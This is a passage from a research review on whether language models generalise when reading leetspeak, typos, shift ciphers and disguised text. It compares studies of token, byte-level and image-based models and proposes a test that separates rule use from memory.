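Switching off the same number of random neurons never lowered performance by more than 2 points. But switching off the typo neurons hurt performance on clean text at least as much as on text with a typo. So these neurons can't be a separate spelling corrector, and Tsuji and colleagues accept that they probably also help with ordinary grammar and word structure.

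Many of these typo neurons were in the early layers of the Gemma models and the late layers of the Llama and Qwen models, and all the models had many in the middle layers. When a Gemma model answered correctly despite a typo, more of the active typo neurons were in layers about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network. Earlier research had linked those layers to the use of wider context, so Tsuji and colleagues suggest that models correct typos partly from nearby letters and partly from the whole sentence.

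#### Following the damage from layer to layer

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of six kinds of input change on GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They scored how much each change altered a model's output, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In the smallest GPT-2, replacing 5 percent of characters at random gave a score of 0.54, while replacing 5 percent of tokens with random ones gave 0.18.

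This comparison makes character changes look more harmful than they are, because changing 5 percent of characters damages roughly a quarter of all words. Replacing 30 percent of tokens, which damages closer to that many words, gave 0.58. Even so, a wrong character in a word seems to have disturbed GPT-2 nearly as much as replacing the whole word with a random one. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the results for DeepSeek-Reasoner show that later models recover damaged words much better.

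Inside GPT-2, character changes also made the hidden states less similar to those for clean text than any other change did. However, Chan and colleagues compared the states position by position. A typo that splits one token into three moves every later word two places along, so many of the comparisons involved different words. They acknowledge this problem. They also traced which attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) could repair the damage, but only when tokens were replaced or reordered, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged. How a model turns a 4 back into an A is therefore still largely unknown.

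### What context alone can supply

The experiments with nonsense words in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) isolate the second factor in the inference formula, because random words leave the model only the context to go on. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. In a passage whose other content words were also nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

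Another example was a sports article from the day of the test, which Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have seen in training. The model turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" back into "88 receptions for 884 yards", presumably because the numbers fit American football. It also recognised that two of the nonsense words were team names, but guessed the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins.

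The clearest evidence that models use knowledge of the world comes from a Reddit post asking whether people in the Netherlands eat *ontbijtspek*, a kind of bacon, raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about the safety of the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 reinterpreted words throughout the text and produced a question about whether *rookvlees*, Dutch smoked beef, was safe to eat straight from the packet.

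Lupyan and Yang measured the effect on 150 passages with GPT-5.1. They scored how close each translation was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for a random passage of the same genre, so the translations contained information about the originals but were often far from exact. The highest score, 0.99, was for an extract from *Great Expectations*, which the model had seen in training. But memorization can't explain all the results, because one unpublished student essay scored 0.92.

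The researchers also replaced every content word with "BLANK", which hid any repetition of a word from the model. The average score stayed at 0.59. It fell to 0.50 when they also replaced auxiliary verbs and prepositions, and to 0.48 when they instead removed capital letters and numerals. Small words, names and numbers evidently carry much of the information. Simple leetspeak often damages these clues, since it alters short words such as "the" and "at" and makes actual numbers hard to distinguish from digits that stand for letters.

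Later text can also help a model recover earlier text. Given one sentence from a story about a mare grazing in a pasture, GPT-5.1 produced a version about a woman pacing in a room, which scored 0.37. With more of the story, the score rose to 0.64, but the new version described a young person playing and still had no horse. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that the model has understood what happened.

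### Whether this counts as top-down feedback

Leivada and colleagues argued that models can't use top-down feedback because it requires grounding in experience. If top-down feedback just means using expectations about the world to identify words, the Dutch example is hard to reconcile with that argument, because a model with no experience of Dutch shops used information about Dutch food to reinterpret an entire text.

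A defender could reply that feedback should be defined more strictly. In a brain, higher levels of processing may send signals back to lower ones and change how they handle the same letters. In a language model, information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards from earlier tokens to later ones. A model that reads "The f14t that the emperor issued" has only "The" as earlier context when it processes "f14t". At later positions, the model can attend to the digits, but it can't change what it already computed for them.

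A model can get around this limit by writing, because each token it writes becomes new input to the network's first layer. Lupyan and Yang found that base models, which have learned only to continue text, couldn't do their task at all. Models with extra training in following instructions did it badly, and only models that reason in writing succeeded. The defender can argue from this that perhaps the network itself has no top-down feedback and has to imitate it by writing.

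That reply preserves the claim about networks but weakens the claim about what models can do, since many current models reason before they answer. It also depends on the assumption that reading leetspeak requires feedback in the strict sense. Kinoshita and Lagoutaris argued that people read simple leetspeak without such feedback, and Qwen3-30B solved more than two thirds of the problems with 30 percent of their words scrambled, even when it wasn't allowed to rewrite them.

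A better objection is that the two tasks differ. Lupyan and Yang told their models to ignore any resemblance between the nonsense and real words, so the models only had to produce something that fitted the context. A model reading leetspeak has to fit both the context and the characters. "Smoked beef" is a good guess when the original word is gone, but it would be a serious mistake if the text said "b4c0n". Lupyan and Yang also say they have only a vague idea of the mechanism. A model might work top-down, identifying the topic first and using it to interpret the words, or it might build up the topic from many small patterns.

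Pairs of sentences like the two with "f14t" would test the claim more directly, because the spelling is the same in both and only the context can change the answer. A model that reads unambiguous words such as "tr41n" correctly but writes "flat" in both sentences would have the weakness that Leivada and colleagues describe. Researchers could test for feedback in the stricter sense by putting the decisive words after "f14t" and comparing the model's immediate answers with those it gives after written reasoning.

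## Whether leetspeak is outside the training distribution

A model that reads "tr41n" correctly may have translated each digit, or it may have seen "tr41n" so often in training that it knows the string like any other word. The argument's fourth premise is that the leet task tests whether a model can apply the rule, not whether it remembers the strings. That requires out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the training data. But leetspeak can differ from the training data in its strings of characters, its substitution rule or the original sentence, and a text can be unfamiliar in one of these ways but not the others.

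### Strings, rules and sentences

An invented mapping that turns every A into a 7 and every E into a 2 is as simple as the leet table, but people don't write this way.

| | Light leetspeak | Heavy leetspeak | Invented mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Th3 last train l3av3s at nin3. | 7h3 1457 7r41n 134v35 47 n1n3. | Th2 l7st tr7in l27v2s 7t nin2. |
| Strings | Some are common online | Mostly rare, or common with another meaning | Mostly rare |
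| Rule | Familiar | Familiar | Unfamiliar, and 7 usually stands for T |
| Sentence | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |

The string "1457" occurs often online, but it almost never stands for "last". The bottom row stays the same because a disguise doesn't affect how probable the sentence is. Researchers could apply any of the three disguises to an improbable sentence instead.

Heavy leetspeak comes fairly close to meeting the premise, which requires new strings written by a rule the model could have learned. Light leetspeak is a poorer test because a model may have memorized the strings. The invented mapping makes memory much less useful, but it is a fair test only if the prompt includes the key or enough text to infer it.

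Models have had plenty of light leetspeak to learn from. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a database of words as people type them on platforms such as Reddit and Twitter, including "suic1de" and "republic@@ns". It holds more than two million written forms, sorted by sound into over 400,000 groups, though some of these forms are correctly spelled words. Most of the source text came from collections for detecting abusive posts, and people who write such posts have more reason than most to disguise words. Still, people swapped 1 for l, @ for a and 5 for S so often that Le and colleagues built these pairs into the program that groups words by sound.

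The database is weaker evidence about heavy leetspeak. By default, a search returns only forms within three edits of the original word, so a search for "last" would miss "1457", which is four edits away. People also alter words without using digits, such as by adding hyphens, repeating letters or capitalising part of a word ("democRATs"). So a program that replaces every possible letter probably produces text with far more digits than most of what people post.

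### Common and rare ciphers

The best evidence that these kinds of unfamiliarity have different effects comes from shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Rot-13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12, but anyone who knows the method can decode both equally well.

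McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would still do worse on some ciphers and sentences than on others, because they are trained to predict the next word of internet text. The 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an improbable one. The probable sentences were like "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and the improbable ones like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

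*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, covered all 25 shifts. GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, and less than 3 percent on each of the other 22. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had a more general method, but its accuracy was also highest at a shift of 13.

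A sentence's low probability harms decoding most when the model can't apply the cipher's rule reliably. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, but an unreliable model treats several as possible, and the formula that weighs "flat" against "fiat" then favours the more probable one. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and it wrote "changed". Suppose "changed" is 1,000 times more probable than "chanted" in that sentence. If the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by only 100 to 1, "changed" gets a probability of about 91 percent. If its reading favours "chanted" by 100,000 to 1, "chanted" gets 99 percent.

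When GPT-4 could barely apply the rule, the sentence it wrote was sometimes unrelated to the input. Given a shift of 10, it once answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 percent of probable sentences in rot-13 and 11 percent of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference. This suggests that rare strings may be less of an obstacle than an unfamiliar rule or an improbable answer. But the inputs were normally spelled sentences, so the test is only indirect evidence about strings like "7r41n".

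McCoy and colleagues also invented a variant of Pig Latin called Boar Etruscan. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". Boar Etruscan adds "-uv" instead. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were much better at writing Pig Latin than Boar Etruscan. All five models scored higher on Pig Latin when they translated the text back into English, but the difference was reliable only for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. Reading leetspeak is also a kind of decoding, so an invented mapping might reduce accuracy less there than in a writing test.

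In all these experiments, the researchers asked the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. They claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they accepted that better prompts could raise the scores considerably.

### What reasoning changed

Written reasoning greatly reduced the effect of a rule's rarity. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason before answering. The model decoded 92 percent of the most probable sentences and 47 percent of the least probable. It did about as well on a shift of 12 as on a shift of 13 when the sentences were probable, but better on 13 when they were less probable. It also produced far more reasoning tokens for the rarer shift, even when its accuracy was nearly the same on both, so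 the rarer shift was apparently harder for it even on the easy sentences where it scored well.

Later tests show further progress on rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter words common in web text. A model that could handle only shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would score at most 12 percent. When prompted to reason step by step, the largest Llama 3.1 scored 44 percent, GPT-4o scored 80 percent and o3-mini scored 98 percent at its highest reasoning setting. So o3-mini, from early 2025, could apply the rule at almost any shift. The test had no improbable words, so it doesn't show whether the answer's probability still affects accuracy.

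In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave GPT-4o 25 texts of English words and 25 of random nonsense words for each Caesar cipher shift, and told it the shift.

| Text that GPT-4o decoded | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The common shift of 3 helped with English words but not with nonsense words, although a difference of 12 points represents only three texts. Musawi and Lu think the model had memorised how certain English words look in that cipher. The model could also have used its knowledge of English to correct slips, which it can't do when the right answer is nonsense.

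A separate result shows that GPT-4o could produce the correct letter substitutions and still fail to apply them. When the prompt asked for a substitution table before the answer, nearly all its tables were usable, and the substitutions in those were correct. Yet with that prompt it got at most a tenth of the texts with shifts of 6 or 9 right, counting both encoding and decoding. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show that a model never learned a rule, because it may have failed to apply the rule reliably to the whole text.

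How often a rule appears on the web is also becoming a worse guide to how familiar a model is with it. Developers now train models on puzzles whose answers a program can check, using collections such as *REASONING GYM* (2025). *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists shift ciphers and jumbled letters among the training tasks drawn from that collection. A shift of 12 may be familiar to a model trained this way even if it is rare online, and heavy leetspeak could become familiar in the same way.

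A casual test can easily miss these distinctions. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots a rot-13 message asking them to call the writer Christopher (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google did so. But the message used the most common shift and an ordinary request, so a model that relied heavily on memory could also have passed.

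### Changing the spelling to keep knowledge out

Some researchers alter spelling to find out how much of a model's success comes from what it learned in training. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in a language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar from them. A model that learned Welsh in training, for example, can translate without working out the grammar.

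The researchers replaced the letters of each language with other letters, in up to six different ways per problem. They couldn't choose the replacements at random, because solving a problem can depend on how letters are related. The Turkish suffix for "without", for example, is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so a solver needs to notice which vowels go with which form. The researchers moved such pairs as a unit, and two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still led to the answers.

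The best models scored about 59 percent on the original problems, but none scored above 48 percent on the rewritten ones. Scores fell especially far for some widely spoken languages, with average drops across models of 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. Scores fell by a similar amount on five problems the organisers had not yet published online, so the models had probably been using their knowledge of the languages as well as any memorised answers.

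The new spellings also lowered people's scores, by 5.7 points in a trial with 172 people and six of the easier problems. On the same problems, the models' scores fell by an average of 8.6 points, but those of reasoning models fell by only 5.8. A drop on unfamiliar spelling therefore isn't enough to show that a model generalises worse than people.

Khouja and colleagues also checked whether poor tokenization could explain the drop. Splitting the text into single characters didn't raise the scores of Aya-23, a multilingual model. But Aya-23 solved less than 9 percent of the original problems, so this test can't rule out an effect on stronger models.

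Solvers can reason through these puzzles in the new spelling without recovering the old one. The leet task requires them to restore the original words, and a model's knowledge of which words and sentences are common helps it do this.

### Right answers to unreadable questions

A model familiar with a question can answer it correctly even when the text is unreadable. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested five models on damaged programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews. They used 20 well-known problems from about 2015 and 20 from March 2025, after all five models had been released. The researchers added typing errors, deleted words or cut off the end of the text, at ten levels of damage.

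At the third level, scores fell by 5 percent on the old problems and 49 percent on the new ones. At the three highest levels, the models solved 122 of 900 damaged versions of the old problems and none of 900 versions of the new ones. Four researchers with strong programming skills judged that they couldn't understand any of the problems beyond the fifth level. This is only a rough human baseline, because they estimated it from samples and didn't try to solve the problems.

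The new problems were also harder. Without damage, the models solved about 61 percent of the old problems and 33 percent of the new ones. But if damage had reduced both scores in the same proportion, the models would have solved about 65 of the 900 badly damaged new versions. They solved none, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

All five models solved a problem when only "Given a signed 32-bit integ" was left of it. They wrote code to reverse the digits of a number, though the remaining text doesn't mention reversing. Someone who had practised on LeetCode might make the same guess. Sendyka and colleagues call this "eager pattern matching" and showed that it can mislead a model even when the text is intact. When they asked for the separate medians of two unsorted lists, all five models wrote code for a well-known problem that asks for one median of two sorted lists.

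A right answer in the leet task can be suspect for the same reason. A model that reads "70 b3 0r n07 70 b3" correctly may have translated the digits or just recognised Hamlet. Suppose a model that has learned the rule for turning digits into letters restores 95 percent of probable sentences and 90 percent of improbable ones, while a model without the rule restores 60 percent and 5 percent from context. If the two kinds of model seem equally likely beforehand, a right answer raises the probability that the model has the rule to only 61 percent when the sentence is probable, compared with 95 percent when it is improbable.

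A wrong answer can also make a model look worse than it is. The model that wrote "changed" for "chanted" had decoded nearly every letter of the sentence.

### A test that could separate rule from memory

Researchers could separate these explanations by combining familiar and invented mappings with probable and improbable sentences. One set of four might look like this:

| Mapping | "She signed the letter with a pen." | "She signed the letter with a pan." |
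|---|---|---|
| Familiar (A to 4, E to 3) | Sh3 sign3d th3 l3tt3r with 4 p3n. | Sh3 sign3d th3 l3tt3r with 4 p4n. |
| Invented (A to 7, E to 2) | Sh2 sign2d th2 l2tt2r with 7 p2n. | Sh2 sign2d th2 l2tt2r with 7 p7n. |

Every version changes 7 of 33 characters, a severity of 21 percent. The digits are in the same places, so a tokeniser that separates letters from digits splits all four at the same points. Within each row, the pen and the pan differ by only one digit.

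A model that always writes "pen" is relying on the context of the sentence. If it writes "pan" in the first row but not in the second, it has learned the leet table but can't apply a new one equally well. If it gets all four right, and keeps doing so across many other sentences, mappings and levels of severity, its generalisation on this task isn't shallow. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) has already used a similar design with ciphers, combining 25 shifts with five levels of word probability, with and without written reasoning.

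The prompt should state the key in some trials, because finding a key can be much harder than using one. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) scrambled the alphabets of ten languages and found that GPT-5.1 couldn't undo the scrambling when given neither the key nor the language, even with step-by-step instructions. The sentence about the pen reveals much more about its key. "Th2" suggests that 2 means E, and a 7 on its own before a noun is probably "a".

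The invented mapping also has to be as easy to apply as the familiar one. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 83 percent of texts in rot-13 but only 5, 58 and 39 percent in three ciphers of their own design. Those ciphers required other operations, such as rearranging letters within words, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the difference. Even a simple mapping can be harder if it conflicts with a familiar one, as 7 for A does with 7 for T. A second invented mapping could avoid this conflict by using 2 for A and 9 for E, since the compact leet table uses neither digit.

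Another version should replace each letter with a new random digit each time it appears, to show how much a model can recover from context alone. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with whole tokens, swapping them in product reviews either consistently or at random and giving models 20 examples to learn from. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether a review was positive 72.3 percent of the time with consistent swaps and 64.7 percent with random ones. With 50 examples the gap grew to 10 points, so even a small model could learn something about a new mapping from the prompt.

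A program should compute the answers, because a wrong answer can go unnoticed in an answer key if it is a plausible word. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes an example that decodes NWTPYE, with a shift of 11, as "CIPHER", but moving each letter back 11 places gives "CLIENT".

People should take the same test with the same mappings, because a 4 looks like an A to them and a 7 doesn't. If people also make more mistakes with the invented mapping, a similar drop in a model's score wouldn't be evidence that the model generalises less well than they do.

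## Models that read bytes or images of text

The argument's third premise is that the form of the input doesn't by itself explain why models fail. Researchers can test this by giving models the same text in another form. If a model fails on "l4ngu4g3" as tokens, but a similar model succeeds when given its bytes or an image of it, the failure is only weak evidence of how well such models generalise.

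### The blind-spot view

In *A blind spot for large language models*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023) divided the information in language into two kinds. Diegetic information is what a model can work out from how words occur together, which is roughly their meaning. Supradiegetic information is the words' physical form, such as the shapes of letters and the sounds of syllables. People get both kinds when they read, but ChatGPT got only the diegetic kind. When the researchers gave it the cuneiform names of a Sumerian king and a goddess, and then only the ends of those names, its descriptions of the signs hardly changed, so it seemed to be describing signs they had removed.

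Leetspeak doesn't fit this division neatly. The resemblance between 4 and A is supradiegetic, but a model can learn the swap from text because "h4cker" appears in the same kinds of sentences as "hacker". Zimmerman and colleagues limit the blind spot to what a model can't derive from context, so it excludes common leetspeak but includes look-alikes that people have rarely or never used.

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, turned a similar idea into a test called the H-Test. In each of its ten tasks, a model sees up to 50 short texts labelled A or B and must label a new one. The prompt doesn't state the rule, which might be that the A texts rhyme, read the same backwards or end with punctuation. Guessing would score 50 percent. Of six leading models from 2023, five averaged between 45 and 52 percent, and Claude 2 scored about 60. Extra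 examples made little difference, and having the models write out their reasoning generally lowered the scores.

In June 2024, however, GPT-4o scored 75.0 percent and Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 percent. Both models accept images, but that may not be why they did better, since an open model with added vision scored only 54.9 percent. Lee and Lim couldn't explain the improvement.

Most of the tasks don't require sight or hearing; a short program could check whether a text ends with a full stop or repeats a word. The older models may have failed mainly because they couldn't find an unstated rule among 50 odd sentences. The human baseline is also weak because it comes from only four students, who each named all ten rules but didn't label the test items. The H-Test is therefore weak evidence that text-only models can't perceive the form of language, and its 2023 scores did not predict the 2024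 scores well.

### From tokens to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter or a digit takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. A byte-level model reads these bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary of word pieces. It looks up a vector for each byte in a table with one row per byte value, processes the vectors and predicts the next byte.

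| Text | Bytes |
|---|---|
| language | 108, 97, 110, 103, 117, 97, 103, 101 |
| l4ngu4g3 | 108, 52, 110, 103, 117, 52, 103, 51 |

Five of the eight bytes stay the same and keep their places, whereas GPT-2's tokeniser replaces one token with at least six others. But byte 52, which encodes 4, is no more closely related to byte 97, which encodes a, than any other byte is, so the model still has to learn from text that 4 can stand for a. The same is true of homoglyphs, since a Cyrillic а is encoded as bytes 208 and 176. This helps explain why ByT5, after training on one set of look-alikes, failed on others.

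Reading text as bytes also makes sequences longer. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so a model that handled every byte separately would need 4.4 times as many steps for the same text. Attention compares pairs of positions, so the model would need about 19 times as many comparisons.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced this cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small byte-level model first estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v, given the bytes before it. Its uncertainty is the entropy

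H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all 256 values. Entropy is zero when the next byte is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. In the simplest version, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the M is there, the rest of "Mozart" is easy and can share a patch.

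A small encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a large network processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the output back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation but runs only once per patch. In the main model, patches averaged about 4.5 bytes, close to the length of Llama 3's tokens.

Leetspeak could still disturb this process. The letter after an unexpected 4 is harder to predict, which probably creates extra patches. The encoder also looks up sequences of three to eight bytes, and only one of the six three-byte sequences in "l4ngu4g3", "ngu", also occurs in "language".

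### What bytes gain on noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues compared their model, BLT, with a Llama 3 model trained on the same data and with Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much. All three had 8 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a text.

| Change to the text | Llama 3, same data | BLT | Llama 3.1, more data |
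|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| A tenth of characters dropped | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Repeated characters | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

On average, the five changes lowered Llama 3's score by about 22 points and BLT's by about 16. Switching from tokens to bytes therefore removed roughly a quarter of the loss. Llama 3.1's score also fell by about 16 points, so more training data helped as much as switching to bytes. None of the five changes replaces letters with digits, and switching to bytes could remove a quite different share of the loss on leetspeak.

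CUTE, another test in the same study, includes a task closer to leetspeak, in which the model replaces one letter of a word with another, such as every a in "page" with m. BLT did this correctly 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for Llama 3 and 1.2 percent for Llama 3.1. BLT could spell words almost perfectly, so it had access to the letters, but it still failed at more than half of the substitutions even though the prompt stated the rule. These scores may exaggerate the gap between the models. Both Llama models scored zero when asked whether a word contained a given letter, which is worse than guessing yes or no, so they probably answered in the wrong format. Pagnoni and colleagues accept that better prompts might have helped the Llama models.

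Other byte-level models have had mixed results. *ByT5* (2021) reports that its model lost less performance than its token-based counterpart, mT5, under similar kinds of noise. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a model that combines bytes into words lost a third as much accuracy as a token-based model when the prompt was all in capitals. But the byte-level models in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), which were trained to imitate token-based ones, became less robust in the second stage of training. A small model in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) averaged 29.0 percent on clean and altered HellaSwag questions, against 27.7 percent for a standard network, but both scores are so close to the 25 percent expected from guessing that the difference is weak evidence.

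### Text as a picture

Models that read images of text receive the shapes of the characters. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, built translation models that draw each sentence as a greyscale image and cut it into overlapping slices. A small image network turns each slice into a vector, and an ordinary translation network produces the translation from these vectors. A changed letter affects only the slices that contain it. German sentences averaged about 65 slices at a typical setting, compared with 32 tokens, and training took about twice as long.

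The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On unaltered text, the image model scored 35.1 for German and 36.2 for French, against 33.6 and 36.7 for the token model. Replacing every Russian letter that has a Latin look-alike barely lowered the image model's score but pushed the token model's score towards zero.

Leetspeak lowered the scores of both the image models and the token models. With up to 30 percent of words altered, the image models scored more than 5 points higher than the token models in both German and French, but their lead shrank as more words changed. One French sentence, about a 70-year-old man who wanted a new hip, had "an5" for "ans" (years) and "un3" for "une" (a). In the token model's output, the man was 75 and the hip was his third new one, apparently because the model treated the digits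 as numbers. The image model got both details right.

Salesky and colleagues point out that in many fonts a 4 looks no more like an "a" than a 7 looks like a "z", so leetspeak depends more on convention than on appearance. This would explain why images helped less with leetspeak than with homoglyphs. Replacing a letter with a digit changes the tokens around it but not the appearance of the neighboring letters, which may account for some of the advantage that images did give. Researchers could check this by comparing look-alike digits with unrelated ones, as Perea and colleagues did with human readers.

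#### Language models trained on pixels

In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model that both reads and writes text as images. They compared it with a token model about a quarter of its size, trained on the same collection of text. When the models supplied the last word of unaltered English passages, the token model scored 18.8 percent and the largest version of MIXAR scored 13.4 percent. The researchers then replaced letters with characters that look almost the same. MIXAR overtook the token model when somewhere between 5 and 20 percent of letters had been replaced. At 40 percent, the token model scored about zero, while MIXAR still scored several percent.

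MIXAR's own decline is surprising because the replacements barely changed the image of the text. Its accuracy also fell sharply when the text appeared in a font it hadn't seen in training. MIXAR has no tokeniser, so tokenisation can't explain this. It looks like shallow generalisation, since someone who can read one ordinary font can usually read another.

Pixel models can also be harder to train. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a pixel model called PIXEL with BERT, a token model trained on similar text. After both learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, PIXEL classified 85.9 percent of clean reviews correctly and BERT 92.3 percent. PIXEL lost much less accuracy when the text contained typos, but on another task its training failed completely at settings that worked every time for BERT.

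Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, made a closer comparison by giving the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, either typed text or pictures of it. On the MMLU knowledge test, the model scored 61.9 percent with typed questions and 32.3 percent with pictures. Extra training on pictures raised the picture score to 52.5 percent. After that training, typos and accented look-alikes lowered the score less for pictures than for typed text. This may be partly because the picture version started closer to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, with about 27 points to lose compared with 37 for the typed version. Pictures barely helped the model unscramble words. It got 12.5 percent right with pictures and 10.9 percent with typed text.

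A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also did worse with pictures of text in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), scoring 68.5 percent on MMLU versus 76.0 percent with typed text. Replacing typed leetspeak with a screenshot would therefore remove one difficulty but add another.

### Text that people read and vision models miss

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, split 100 eight-letter words in half and printed the two halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green. Ten people read all of them correctly. GPT-5, the best model, read about 20 percent correctly, and the models often gave unrelated or incoherent answers. But the prompts put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers told the models to answer without thinking, and in the more detailed prompt they called the halves "diagonally fused", which doesn't describe the images well.

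Shrinking the images made a much larger difference in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, a study by İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026). Each of their 300 images contained two overlapping texts, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read the shaded text exactly in 96.3 percent of cases. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in at most 1 percent of cases, even when told to ignore the outlines. When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text in 94 to 100 percent of cases.

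The models could read blurred letters very well, but not with sharp outlines on top. The results for the large images alone might have wrongly suggested that the models couldn't recognise blurred letters. People could also change their input, by moving back from the screen or squinting.

Vision models can also recognise the letters in an image and still write something else. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested 15 systems on copying text from images in which some words had scrambled letters. Qwen3.5-4B replaced 27 percent of these words with the correctly spelled originals, and olmOCR-2, a model specialised in reading documents, replaced 59 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and conventional text-recognition software replaced none. Such corrections are errors in a copying task but are required in the leet task, so a test must specify whether the model should give the printed characters or the intended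 words.

### Training on altered text

Developers can also keep the tokeniser and add altered text to the training data. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017) found that this made translation and grammatical tagging considerably more robust. The gains were largest when the noise in training matched the noise in the test, and they carried over to only some other kinds of noise. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out that too much noise in training can also make a model worse on clean text.

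Training a model on more examples of a task doesn't always improve its performance on that task. Lee and Lim trained GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 examples of each H-Test task and then tested it on that task. Its average score rose only from 52.3 to 52.8 percent.

If a model learns leetspeak from extra training, the format of its input didn't prevent it from learning the substitutions. To find out whether it can also apply a new set of substitutions, researchers would need to test it on an invented mapping.

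### Separating the possible causes

A model might fail on leetspeak for several reasons, and each predicts a different pattern of improvement.

| Cause of failure | Bytes instead of tokens | Picture instead of typed text | Leet table in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tokeniser breaks up the word | Should help | Should help | Should help little |
| The model doesn't know that 4 can mean A | Should not help | Should help if the shapes are similar enough | Should help |
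| The model knows the table but makes slips in using it | May help | May help | Should help little |

The existing comparisons don't isolate these causes well, because models that take different kinds of input usually differ in size or training too. Of the studies described here, only the one by Salesky and colleagues tested leetspeak itself, and its models were small translation systems from 2021. The results only partly support the third premise. The form of the input accounted for some of the drop in performance on altered text, but byte and image models also did worse when the text was altered.

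A model that reads leetspeak from images hasn't necessarily learned which digits stand for which letters, because it might take a 4 for a badly drawn A. People may also read leetspeak by its shapes. If they do, their success isn't evidence that they apply a rule that models lack, and a text-only model that translates the digits correctly has solved a harder problem than they have.

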